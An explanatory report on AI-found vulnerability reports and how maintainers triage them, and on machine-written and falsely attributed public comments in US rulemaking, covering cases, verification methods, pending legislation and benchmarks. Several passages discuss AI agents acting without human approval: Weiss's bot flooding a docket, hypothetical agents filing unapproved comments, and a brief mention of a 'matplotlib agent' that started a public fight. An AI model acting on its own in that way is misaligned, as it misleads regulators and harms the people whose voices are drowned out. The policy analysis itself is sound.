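The share of findings with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. That increase doesn't prove that maintainers are overwhelmed, because Anthropic had sent some of the reports only days earlier and may not know of every fix. Maintainers had responded to 71% of the findings by November.

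On the same dashboard, outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. The firms counted any real bug, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. By that standard, 91% of curl's batch was valid, rather than 11%. Both results suggest that Anthropic's models usually find something real, and the lower figure at curl reflects its maintainers' view of which bugs matter for security. A sender who advertises a 94% success rate may therefore still leave maintainers with many reports to sort through.

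Even a single sender can report the same bug twice. In November, Anthropic lowered its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated each other (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

### A triage procedure

A project can reduce its own work by asking senders to do more of it and by deciding early which reports need a full assessment. The steps below draw heavily on curl's policy and on the advice to senders in Stenberg (2026), *Do excellent vulnerability reports*.

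1. Publish a list of problems that don't count as vulnerabilities. curl's includes small memory leaks, most crashes that a malicious server can cause, and faults that appear only when a programmer misuses the library.
2. Require a short summary that a person wrote, covering the problem and the harm it could do.
3. Run the reproducer on the latest release. It is a stranger's code, so run it on an isolated machine.
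4. Check for duplicates among open reports, past advisories and the sender's other findings.
5. Decide whether the flaw could realistically hurt users. If not, handle it as an ordinary bug.
6. Use the sender's patch as a draft, and test it before merging.
7. Ask anyone with several findings to send the most serious first and the rest at an agreed pace.

The summary is a quick test of whether the sender understands the report. Stenberg says that anyone who can't explain the flaw and its effects in a few sentences needs to study it further. An agent can also write a convincing summary, so the test works best alongside a reproducer, which is much harder to fake. The Linux kernel developers also ask AI assistants for a reproducer.

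A maintainer should look at any report that plausibly describes a serious flaw, even if it doesn't meet all of these requirements. Someone who notices that a program is exposing passwords may not know how to write a patch, and a project would be foolish to reject the report for lack of one. An incomplete report of a minor flaw can go back to the sender.

Maintainers can use the sender's own severity rating to help decide which reports to handle first. Reporters rarely understate a flaw, so one they rate LOW can usually wait. A HIGH rating is much weaker evidence, particularly if senders learn that it gets them a faster answer. Maintainers should check whether the claimed harm is possible before giving such a report priority.

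A severity threshold also saves time for people outside the project. Each new CVE for curl prompts security teams around the world to check and update their systems, which is wasted work if nobody could exploit the flaw. Maintainers can still fix the bug without issuing a CVE, as they did with the leading dot.

Spacing out reports leaves users exposed to unreported flaws for longer. It suits minor flaws, but an operator should never delay reporting a serious one to keep to a schedule. The operator should also ask maintainers before sending a large batch, since some would prefer a single list and others separate reports.

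Suppose an operator's agent finds 20 possible vulnerabilities in a small project whose maintainers have ten hours a week for security. Each one takes three hours to assess fully, so assessing all 20 would take six weeks. The operator first reruns the reproducers on the latest release, and four no longer work. Another eight are on the project's published list of non-issues, so the operator sets them aside as ordinary bugs. That leaves eight to report as vulnerabilities.

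The operator reports the most serious finding privately the same day, with a reproducer and a summary in their own words, and asks how the maintainers would like to receive the other seven. The maintainers ask for a short list and recognize three of the seven as duplicates of reports they already have. That leaves five findings that need a full assessment, which takes 15 hours, or a week and a half. The operator can send the eight ordinary bugs later, two at a time, with a tested fix for each.

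## What rulemaking dockets show about machine-written comments

Comment campaigns used false names on a huge scale before chatbots existed. Critics have accused several recent campaigns of using AI to do the same, but the evidence for false names is much stronger than the evidence for AI. There is no good evidence that a modern AI agent filed comments on its own in any of the best-known cases.

| Case | What arrived | Did AI write it? | Who sent it |
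|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2017 | Over 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of them fake | No, simpler software did | Paid marketing firms, a student and others |
| Idaho, 2019 | 1,001 test comments | Yes | A student's bot |
| South Coast, California, 2025 | Over 20,000 emails | Disputed | A paid campaign |
| Bay Area, California, 2025 | Emails, at least 10 without consent | Unproven | An advocacy campaign |
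| North Carolina, 2025 | Mass emails | Unproven | An advocacy campaign |
| Washington State, 2026 | Over 170,000 sign-ins | Disputed | Unknown |

Not all of these were rulemakings. The Idaho comments were about the state's request to change its health insurance program, the North Carolina emails went to county commissioners, and the Washington sign-ins were about a tax bill.

### Net neutrality, 2017

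In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew a record 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a $4.2 million campaign for repeal, which the broadband industry ran through a nonprofit called Broadband for America. The campaign paid marketing firms to recruit consumers as supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes. Nearly all the firms "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the attorney general's report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had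 direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) reproduces the opening of the report, which describes a comment supporting repeal in the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments to the FCC, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* explains that the student supported net neutrality and used software that attached invented names and addresses.

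None of this required a language model. Some campaigns varied their letters by swapping phrases, such as "I strongly", "I want to" and "I'd like to". With three choices for each of eight phrases, software can produce 3⁸, or 6,561, versions of one sentence. Analysts could detect this later because the same phrases recurred in the same positions. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* cites an analysis that found only 800,000 comments, less than 4%, likely to be unique and authentic. The attorney general's count leaves about four million genuine comments. The two figures probably differ because people who willingly send a form letter have consented to the comment, even though it isn't unique.

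Text analysis was also unreliable for identifying who was responsible. Writing before the attorney general's report, Weiss put the total number of comments supporting net neutrality at about five million. Investigators later traced more than that to the one student.

### An experiment in Idaho

Weiss, a 21-year-old undergraduate, wanted to know what would happen if every fake comment were original. He had seen how much effort advocacy groups put into getting good comments from the public, and he told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that he wanted agencies to understand the possible consequences of their policies.

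He chose a federal website that was collecting comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid program, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. The experiment had four steps:

1. Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it further on earlier public comments.
2. A bot used the model to write comments and submitted them through the website's form between October 26 and 30, 2019.
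3. Weiss stopped the bot once it had supplied more than half of all the comments, and then formally withdrew them.
4. He asked 108 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether a sample of the comments came from a human or a bot.

The bot submitted 1,001 of the 1,810 comments, or 55.3%. The raters, who had practiced on more obvious examples, classified its comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Many of the comments were relevant to Idaho's plan, and some described personal experience, which the bot could not have had.

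The raters were not officials who knew Medicaid, so the experiment doesn't show that agency staff would have believed the comments. The docket was also small, so about a thousand comments were enough to outnumber all the others. But Weiss used a model that is extremely weak by today's standards, and the website accepted every comment it wrote.

This is the clearest documented case of software writing and filing comments in bulk. The bot meets a broad definition of an agent if no one approved the comments individually. But it had little freedom, because Weiss chose the docket and when to stop, and the program repeated one task.

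### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have charged fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set targets for selling electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 deaths. The board usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules and voted them down 7 to 5.

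The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation (*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology). Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, a leading opponent of the rules. He didn't tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

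CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about one in 25 sent a message. That is possible, but Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes reasons for doubt that the agency's staff found. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is weak evidence of fraud, because an advocacy company can send emails for supporters who consent. The misdirected thanks suggest that nobody read that email carefully, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

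The evidence that AI wrote the emails is thin. The Los Angeles Times said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, although the headline on the reprint calls the comments AI-generated. Clevinger later denied that CiviClick had used AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The agency found the emails' language and metadata suspicious but did not conclude that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

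The Los Angeles case is best described as a paid campaign in which a known company sent messages that may have been written with AI. That article also says "AI agents" are influencing decisions there, but nothing it reports shows an agent working alone.

### What five replies can show

The agency's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they knew about them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed sending an email and three said they knew nothing about it.

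Three out of five is 60%, but five replies are too few for a precise estimate. If the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share who knew nothing about their emails would run from about 15% to 95%, or about 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

Even that range is too narrow, because the five were the 3% who chose to answer, not a random sample. Someone whose name was misused might be angry enough to reply, which would make denials look too common. But people who had never heard of the rules might also delete a strange message from an air quality agency, and invented people couldn't answer at all. Without assumptions about the other 167, the share of the 172 who knew nothing about the emails could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

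A higher response rate would have helped far more than a bigger mailing. If all 172 had replied and 60% had denied knowledge, the confidence interval would have been about 53% to 67%, assuming the agency had picked them at random.

The three people who denied sending or authorizing the emails may have forgotten clicking a button on a campaign page, but if even one of them is right, somebody emailed a public agency in a real person's name without their knowledge. The replies don't show whether AI wrote the emails, because the agency didn't ask how they were written.

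### Whether the emails changed the vote

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but in a sponsored article promoting the campaign. The vote was 7 to 5, so two members changing sides would have reversed the result.

The board was also under plenty of other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against them. In the weeks before the vote, a US attorney in California warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The vote was so close that the emails may well have decided it, but nobody has shown that they did.

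Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported on the case in spring 2026. In a letter sent by the Sierra Club, 22 state and local officials also urged the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to the group's press release, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. The release describes all 20,000 emails as AI-generated, which goes beyond the evidence.

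### Similar complaints elsewhere

The letter from the 22 officials also covers a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. A group called the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, a platform that advertises its AI features, to email the regional air district's board about pollution rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the emails in their names, including Anthony Clewis, who said his was "forged." These ten cases are better evidence of false attribution than South Coast's three, but they don't show how many of the campaign's emails were false, whether AI wrote them, or whether an agent sent them.

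In North Carolina, emails sent through CiviClick supported a proposed gas pipeline. When two county commissioners replied to the apparent constituents, those people said they hadn't sent the messages. As in the Bay Area, the evidence suggests an organized campaign that misused people's names, but AI's role is unproven.

Washington State had a larger dispute in February 2026 over a proposed income tax on millionaires. The Spokesman-Review reported that the legislature's website lets people register support or opposition before a hearing, apparently without checking who they are. According to KVI, opponents signed in 61,359 times while the bill was in the Senate and another 115,028 times in the House. The previous record was about 40,000.

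The names included dozens of leaders of unions that supported the tax, according to Wilson (2026) in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*. A state senator's name appeared twice, and she said somebody had used it without her consent. April Berg, chair of the House Finance Committee, said the system was easy to manipulate (Washington State House Democrats, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax*, 2026).

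Wilson describes the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system, but critics of the fraud claims dispute how much of the opposition was automated. Registering a name and a position takes no writing, so an ordinary script could have submitted the sign-ins. An unpopular tax can also attract many real opponents, and a few dozen false names don't show that most of the 170,000 sign-ins were fake.

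### Two FCC proceedings with few AI comments

Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* tested whether AI comments were overwhelming regulators by running all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through the detector Pangram. One proceeding, with 61 comments, concerned moving telephone networks to internet technology, and the other, with 83, concerned rules for satellites. Pangram classed 131 comments, or 91%, as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and it found some sign of AI in the other 11. Claude wrote the post from a researcher's prompts.

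Pangram flagged 4.6% of individual passages in the telephone proceeding and 1.2% in the satellite one. AI scores can vary widely within a single comment, as in a filing by the satellite company Embratel TVSAT. The filing's first seven passages, including the company's arguments about foreign ownership, scored 4% or less. Many of the later ones scored above 50%, and a numbered list of proposals reached 79%.

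The Technology Policy Institute suggests that lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used AI for the more routine parts. That seems likely, although formulaic legal writing might score higher even when a person writes it. If the institute is right, the filing is an AI-assisted comment from a company that stands behind it, and counting it with fake letters would be misleading.

The result is reassuring about these two proceedings but is weak evidence about mass campaigns. Most of the commenters were companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations. They gain little by sending a thousand versions of a satellite licensing argument, because the agency needs to read it only once. Organizers who want to show popular support have a reason to send thousands of comments, and they will choose a controversial rule.

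### Why a few dockets dominate the total

In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov, an average of 317 per docket. A few dockets attract most of the comments. One 2026 proposal on federal grants has 164,654 posted comments, about 2,300 times as many as a docket the size of the two FCC proceedings.

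Suppose, for example, that 1,000 small dockets receive 70 comments each, and AI wrote 1% of them. One controversial docket receives 150,000 comments, and AI wrote half. A researcher who tests a few dockets at random will almost certainly find an AI share of about 1%. But across all 1,001 dockets, AI wrote 75,700 of the 220,000 comments, or 34%. Both figures would be correct, but the 1% figure would be of no use to an official responsible for the large docket.

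A rise in the number of comments isn't good evidence of AI either. Marcum and Paine found that published comments averaged 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. But comments had already increased about sixfold between the period before 2008 and the 2008 to 2015 period, long before chatbots.

The totals can be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone attaching a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one docket, whose count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The federal grants proposal showed 496,606 comments received, about three times the number posted, and reporters cited the figure as half a million. A technical order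 for one Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

A person could therefore make a docket appear to have received many comments by typing one number. Counting only posted comments can understate the total, because some agencies post a single example to represent thousands of identical letters. The docket for the Environmental Protection Agency's 2026 rule on protected waters lists 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. The share of comments written by AI would mean different things depending on which number the researcher used.

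### How common machine-written comments are

No one seems to have published an estimate of the share of all federal comments in 2026 that AI wrote. Spangher and colleagues, who assembled the largest collection of comments, leave AI detection to future work. Even with a perfect detector, an average over their whole collection would mostly reflect comments written before AI chatbots were widely used, because about 25 million of the 42.3 million comments come from the 2017 net neutrality docket.

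In July 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that members of the public were using AI to help write comments on tax regulations, which made duplicates harder for the Internal Revenue Service to spot. GAO did not measure how common this was. A 2023 proposal on digital assets received more than 44,000 comments, according to CFO Brew, but we can't tell from that total how many involved AI. Some people told auditors they had used AI, which is evidence of AI-assisted comments but not of agents filing on their own.

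The closest large measurement is of consumer complaints rather than rulemaking comments. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that about 18% of the text in complaints about financial services was AI-assisted by late 2024. Growth appeared to have leveled off by then, though they note that newer models' writing may have become harder to detect.

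Complaints and comments both come from members of the public who want an institution to act, so 18% is a useful hint about how readily people use AI for this kind of writing. But applying the figure directly to dockets would be a mistake, because the complaint data are two years old and a person complaining about their own bank is unlikely to send the same complaint thousands of times.

### Comments from agents acting alone

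There also seems to be no well-documented case of a modern AI agent deciding to comment on a federal rule and filing the comment by itself. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that comes close. A citizen registers an objection to housing projects, and the system automatically submits it as a comment on every project under review. If the service works as described, a real person has authorized each comment but may never have seen the project it concerns.

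The lack of known cases is weak evidence that agents aren't commenting. A docket normally shows a name and the comment text, so an agent that files under its operator's name leaves the same record as a person. The matplotlib agent attracted attention partly because it was open about being an agent and then started a public fight. An agent that filed one polite comment on a proposed rule would probably go unnoticed.

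Spangher and colleagues provide some evidence of what such an agent might write. They asked several language models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, to comment on proposed rules from 558 dockets, then compared the results with what people had actually said. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a claim by a human commenter. The models were also much less likely to oppose a proposal. With GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, the differences were large:

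| Share of claims | Human comments | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changing the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Make a procedural argument | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Make an argument about values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Draw on experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Most of the models agreed most often with government bodies' comments and least often with labor unions'. Many agents commenting without specific instructions could therefore fill a docket with moderate procedural suggestions that few people feel strongly about. These models are no longer the most capable, and a campaign would tell its agents what to argue, so the results are a better guide to careless use than to deliberate manipulation.

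Telling a model to write as a labor union changed its position more than its arguments. It still wrote mostly about procedure and costs, while real unions wrote most often about safety. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules helped more. The share of its claims that people had also made rose from 18% to 25%. An operator who wants an agent to speak for a group should therefore first ask its members what they want to say.

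## How a government agency can verify, group and weigh comments

A US agency generally must address the arguments in a docket even if it can't tell who sent them. Courts read the Administrative Procedure Act as requiring agencies to answer significant comments, roughly those that raise a relevant point that could change the rule. The agency may accept the point or reject it with reasons, and it can use one paragraph to answer a thousand people who made the same point. If it ignores the point, a court can overturn the rule as arbitrary.

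A rulemaking is not a vote, so an agency can adopt a rule that most commenters oppose if it has good reasons. There is some evidence that agencies work this way. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings and split each rule into separate requirements, such as deadlines and exemptions. The agency revised 62.3% of the requirements that drew at least one opposing comment and 68.3% of those that drew at least one supporting comment, a difference that chance could explain. Opposition could still have a modest effect, because some requirements drew both kinds of comment and each group contained only a few hundred requirements.

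### What depends on the sender

Suppose an AI agent files a comment saying that the required test cannot detect a water pollutant at the proposed limit. The agency can check this without knowing who or what wrote the comment. The statute gives "interested persons" the right to comment, so it is unclear whether the agency owes an answer to an agent acting for no one. But if the agent is right, the rule has a flaw that any opponent could raise, and answering the comment takes little work.

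Personal testimony, such as "my son's asthma got worse after the plant opened", is evidence only if somebody had that experience. Identity also matters when an agency counts supporters, because each false name adds a person who may not exist or may disagree with the comment. This is true even if a human wrote the whole comment.

An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that agencies should take mass expressions of the public's views more seriously. There is a good case for this when a rule depends on value judgments, because people can say what matters to them without supplying technical evidence. But an agency that gives weight to the number of comments has to check the names on them, a step it can mostly skip if it considers only the arguments.

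### From submission to final rule

An agency can act at eight points between receiving a comment and publishing the final rule. Most of these steps burden real commenters, and some burden anonymous ones more.

| Agency's choice | Burden on named commenters | Burden on anonymous commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle at submission | A short delay, and a barrier for some disabled people | The same |
| Confirmation by email | People who miss the message may lose their comment | They must give an address that could identify them |
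| Rules for bulk filing | Supporters of a group may have to file individually | The same |
| Grouping similar comments | Staff may overlook a personal addition to a form letter | The same |
| Labeling | Readers may dismiss a sincere comment | The same |
| Sampling signatories | Unexpected contact from the government | The agency can't confirm their support |
| Removing false names | The agency may remove a real name by mistake | None |
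| Explaining the treatment | None | None |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Regulations.gov, added a reCAPTCHA puzzle so that only "real people" could use the site. The puzzle stops simple scripts, but solving it doesn't prove that a person is doing the rest of the work. Spangher and colleagues collected comments from the site's bulk-download page by having software operate the browser and a person solve the puzzles. An AI agent's operator could likewise solve the puzzles while the agent files comments.

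An agency can confirm a comment by emailing the commenter a link to click. A click shows that somebody controls the address. The email would also alert people whose addresses a campaign had used without permission. However, a forger can submit a stranger's name with the forger's own email address, and an agent with a mailbox can click the link. An agency that uses this check should still read unconfirmed comments for their arguments and exclude them only when it counts supporters.

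In August 2025 GSA closed the Regulations.gov channel that organizations used to file their supporters' comments in bulk, except to federal agencies with approved uses, according to an email quoted by Common Dreams. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025) notes that people can still comment directly on the site. In *No Comment*, Skerry of Public Citizen, a consumer group that used the channel, objects that the closure gives corporations and their lobbyists the upper hand.

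The closure also makes it harder for agencies to question the people behind a bulk campaign. An approved bulk filer is a known organization, but a campaign that automates the public form may leave officials with no one to contact. GSA could reopen the channel to organizations that keep a record of each supporter's consent and let agencies inspect a sample of those records. People who want to remain anonymous could still use the ordinary form, because Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments, according to GSA's guide for software developers.

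Software can group comments with similar wording, although an AI model can reword a letter enough that the software misses the match. Staff should read one full copy from each group and then whatever individual senders changed. For example, 5,000 people might send the same letter about a new reporting form, and the only significant point in the group might be one sender's added sentence that the form has no space for a clinic that operates in two states.

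An agency should label comments with what it knows, such as "one of 5,000 similar letters." It can usually only guess that a comment is "AI-generated." Neither label shows that a comment is insincere.

An agency can contact some of the people named on a campaign's letters to check whether they agreed to send them. In the South Coast case only five people replied, so officials learned very little. An agency would learn more by choosing names at random from each campaign, using contact details from an independent source where possible, and following up with people who don't answer. Staff should ask "Did you agree to send this?" separately from any question about AI. If 5% of a campaign's names were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false name about 95% of the time. The agency should also report how many people it couldn't reach, because some of them may not exist.

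When someone shows that a comment falsely uses their name, the agency should remove the name from public view but keep the text. The agency may still need to answer the argument, and a court may want to see the full record. Staff should first check that the request comes from the person named. Otherwise, a campaign could impersonate its opponents to have their names removed.

The final rule should explain how the agency verified, grouped and weighed the comments. Suppose an agency proposes giving small water systems ten days to report test results and receives 9,000 letters saying that laboratories need three weeks. Staff contact 200 of the signatories at random. Of the 120 who reply, 30 say they never agreed to the letter. The agency writes that a quarter of those who replied denied agreeing to the letter, so the count is unreliable and gets no weight. It still asks the laboratories, learns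 that they do need three weeks, and changes the deadline to 30 days.

### The Administrative Conference's advice

The Administrative Conference adopted recommendations on these problems on June 17, 2021, according to the Free State Foundation (2021). The recommendations are advisory, so agencies can ignore them. The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* summarizes the report behind them, which covers mass comments (identical or nearly identical comments arranged by organizations), computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments, though a single comment can be all three.

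Accounts of the recommendations describe five main pieces of advice:

- Consider tools such as reCAPTCHA and software that finds duplicates.
- Welcome a mass comment as one document with many signatures.
- Consider other ways of displaying large numbers of comments online.
- Tell the public which kinds of comment would help most.
- Be open and consistent about how the agency treats mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments.

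The second and third come from Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*, and the others come from The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021).

Before the vote, the advocacy group Free Press warned agencies not to treat comments from the public at large like fraudulent ones. It welcomed a draft that tried to separate the two but feared that the text might still disparage mass comments as disruptive. The advice to welcome joint letters partly addresses that concern.

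The recommendations predate ChatGPT, and the technical advice is the most outdated because agents can reword letters and may get past puzzles. The advice on joint letters is still more useful. A group that sends one letter with 9,000 signatures does not need to generate 9,000 versions, and the agency only has to answer one argument and sample names from one list.

### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

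Congress is considering a bill that would require some of these checks. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643, the Comment Integrity and Management Act, on July 13, 2026. The House oversight committee approved an amended version on July 22. That version is apparently the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026).

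The bill gives agencies two main duties for comments submitted electronically. An agency must verify "to the greatest extent possible", at the time of submission, whether a human being submitted the comment. It must also reasonably determine, "to the extent practicable", whether each comment is a mass comment, and label the public copies of those that are. The first duty is worded more strongly, and a cautious agency might read it as requiring identity documents or a proof-of-personhood credential, which could shut out people who now comment anonymously. The bill doesn't mention anonymous comments, so the government's guidance would have to protect them.

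A "computer-generated comment" is one whose substance is "primarily generated by computer software", including AI. A "mass comment" is part of an organized submission of many identical or "substantively identical" comments from different signatories. The second definition could sensibly cover letters that an AI model has reworded, but agencies would need more than word matching to find them.

| Deadline after the bill becomes law | Duty |
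|---|---|
| 240 days | The Office of Management and Budget issues guidance |
| 1 year | Each agency sets a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments |
| 18 months | Agencies update their websites |
| 2 years | GAO reports on how to identify computer-generated comments, how common they are and what effect they have |

Agencies would have to write policies on computer-generated comments a year before the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had to advise on how to recognize them. It would be better for GAO to report first, or for agencies to revise their policies after the report.

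The committee approved the bill 24 to 19 on party lines, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later action. The bill still has to pass the House and the Senate, and it will lapse if they don't approve it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

An earlier version of the bill had support from both parties. It passed the House in 2024 and reached the Senate's calendar that December but went no further (FastDemocracy, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, 2024). Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, backed it because it let agencies post one sample of a mass comment if they also gave the number received (speech reproduced in Vote Smart, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*). The 2026 bill originally included the same option, but the amended text omits it (U.S. House of Representatives, *Comment Integrity and Management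 Act*, 2026). Higgins said this year's changes addressed the minority's concerns.

### Testing the bill on two comments

Suppose a nurse asks an agent to help with a comment on hospital staffing. The agent drafts two pages, and the nurse reads them, agrees and submits them. The comment passes the first check because a human submitted it. Whether it counts as computer-generated depends on where the substance came from. If the nurse described the problems of night shifts and the agent turned those notes into prose, the substance is the nurse's. If the agent found the arguments and the nurse only agreed with them, software probably generated most of the substance, even though a real person endorses it.

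The nurse's comment would then fall under the agency's policy on computer-generated comments, and the bill leaves the content of that policy largely open. A clause in the bill keeps it from affecting how agencies consider mass comments, but there is no such clause for computer-generated ones. If the agency gave computer-generated comments less attention, it would penalize the nurse for using a drafting tool. This could also conflict with the agency's duty to answer significant comments, which the bill does not remove.

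The case is harder if the nurse approves the draft and tells the agent to file it. When an assistant posts a letter for someone, that person usually counts as the sender, and it seems fair to treat the nurse the same way. But the bill doesn't define "submitted by a human being", and a strict official could decide that the agent submitted the comment. The guidance should specify that a person who has read and approved a particular comment is its submitter.

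An agent might find the proposed rule, write a comment and file it without anyone's approval. The comment should fail the human check, but an agency may not notice that no person submitted it, since an agent operating a browser can fill in the form as a person would. If the agency does notice, the bill doesn't specify whether to reject, label or accept the comment. The safest course would be to leave it out of any count, mark it as having no confirmed human submitter, and answer any sound argument in it.

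The human check also doesn't stop a person from filing comments in other people's names, since that person is human and would pass it. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said the work began before AI, when his side noticed identical comments from false profiles, some apparently by one man. Agencies would still need to sample signatories to find such comments.

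### When agencies use AI to read comments

Spangher and colleagues count at least seven federal agencies that report using AI tools to help analyze comments. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses one to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Department of Transportation's plans describe using agentic AI to sort comments by category and sentiment.

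Sorting comments by sentiment does little to meet the legal duty. An agency that did this would file "I support this rule, but rural clinics can't meet the deadline" under "support" and could miss the point about the deadline. Stance also seems harder for AI to judge than subject. Fan and Yao compared their AI system with human readers on 100 examples, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.82 on whether a comment addressed a requirement and about 0.70 on the commenter's stance.

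A tool that reads only the comment box can also miss comments altogether. Fan and Yao found that 56.8% of 786,197 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency had their content only in an attached file. Many of these came from organizations.

Former officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made with AI. Agencies must show that they reasoned their way to a decision, and generally no one can trace how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports similar concerns that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

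In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher bases the case for disclosure on existing law. Agencies must already disclose the important facts and data behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions and methods of any computer model they use. Ascher concedes that these duties may not cover every use of AI. But anyone can file a comment asking which tool an agency used, what staff asked it to do and how they checked the results, and Ascher argues that the agency probably has to give a reasoned reply.

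The risk depends on how much of the work the agency hands over to AI. If AI only sorts comments, and officials read them and write the reasons themselves, a court can review those reasons in the usual way. The agency's position is much weaker if AI also drafts the rebuttals and staff barely look at them. A contributor to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, worries about this possibility. Jones and Ünel also warn, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, that agencies may give up transparency to gain efficiency.

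It can be difficult to find out how an agency has used AI. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) describes a lawsuit that a student advocacy group filed in October 2025 to learn how the Education Department had used it in rulemaking. The group believed the department had used AI to review and answer comments.

Public Citizen opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking, but Skerry accepts in a memo that agencies will use it anyway and calls for disclosure and human verification. A complete ban seems too strict for sorting comments, since staff can't carefully read several hundred thousand of them in a few months. Agencies should disclose their use of AI without waiting for a court order, since doing so would take little effort.

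### What the DOCKET benchmark adds

An agency might also ask an AI model what the public would say about a proposal. DOCKETBench, the comparison of AI and human comments by Spangher and colleagues, tests how well models do this. Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims made a new point about a subject that a commenter had raised, and another 8–17% were on subjects that no commenter had raised. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the new points were good, so some could still be useful to an agency.

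The models also covered the provisions more evenly than people did. They commented on 78–99% of the provisions in a typical proposal, while human commenters together addressed 46%. People concentrate on the few provisions that affect them, which helps an agency identify which provisions are likely to cause trouble. Only 5.1% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of people's.

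The models resembled real commenters far more in style than in the claims they made. Between 65% and 82% of their writing habits and ways of framing an argument matched those of real commenters on the same proposal. But in one comparison, safety made up about three quarters of the labor unions' claims and 6% of the models'. An official therefore can't judge from a comment's tone whether it reflects what a union or a patients' group thinks.

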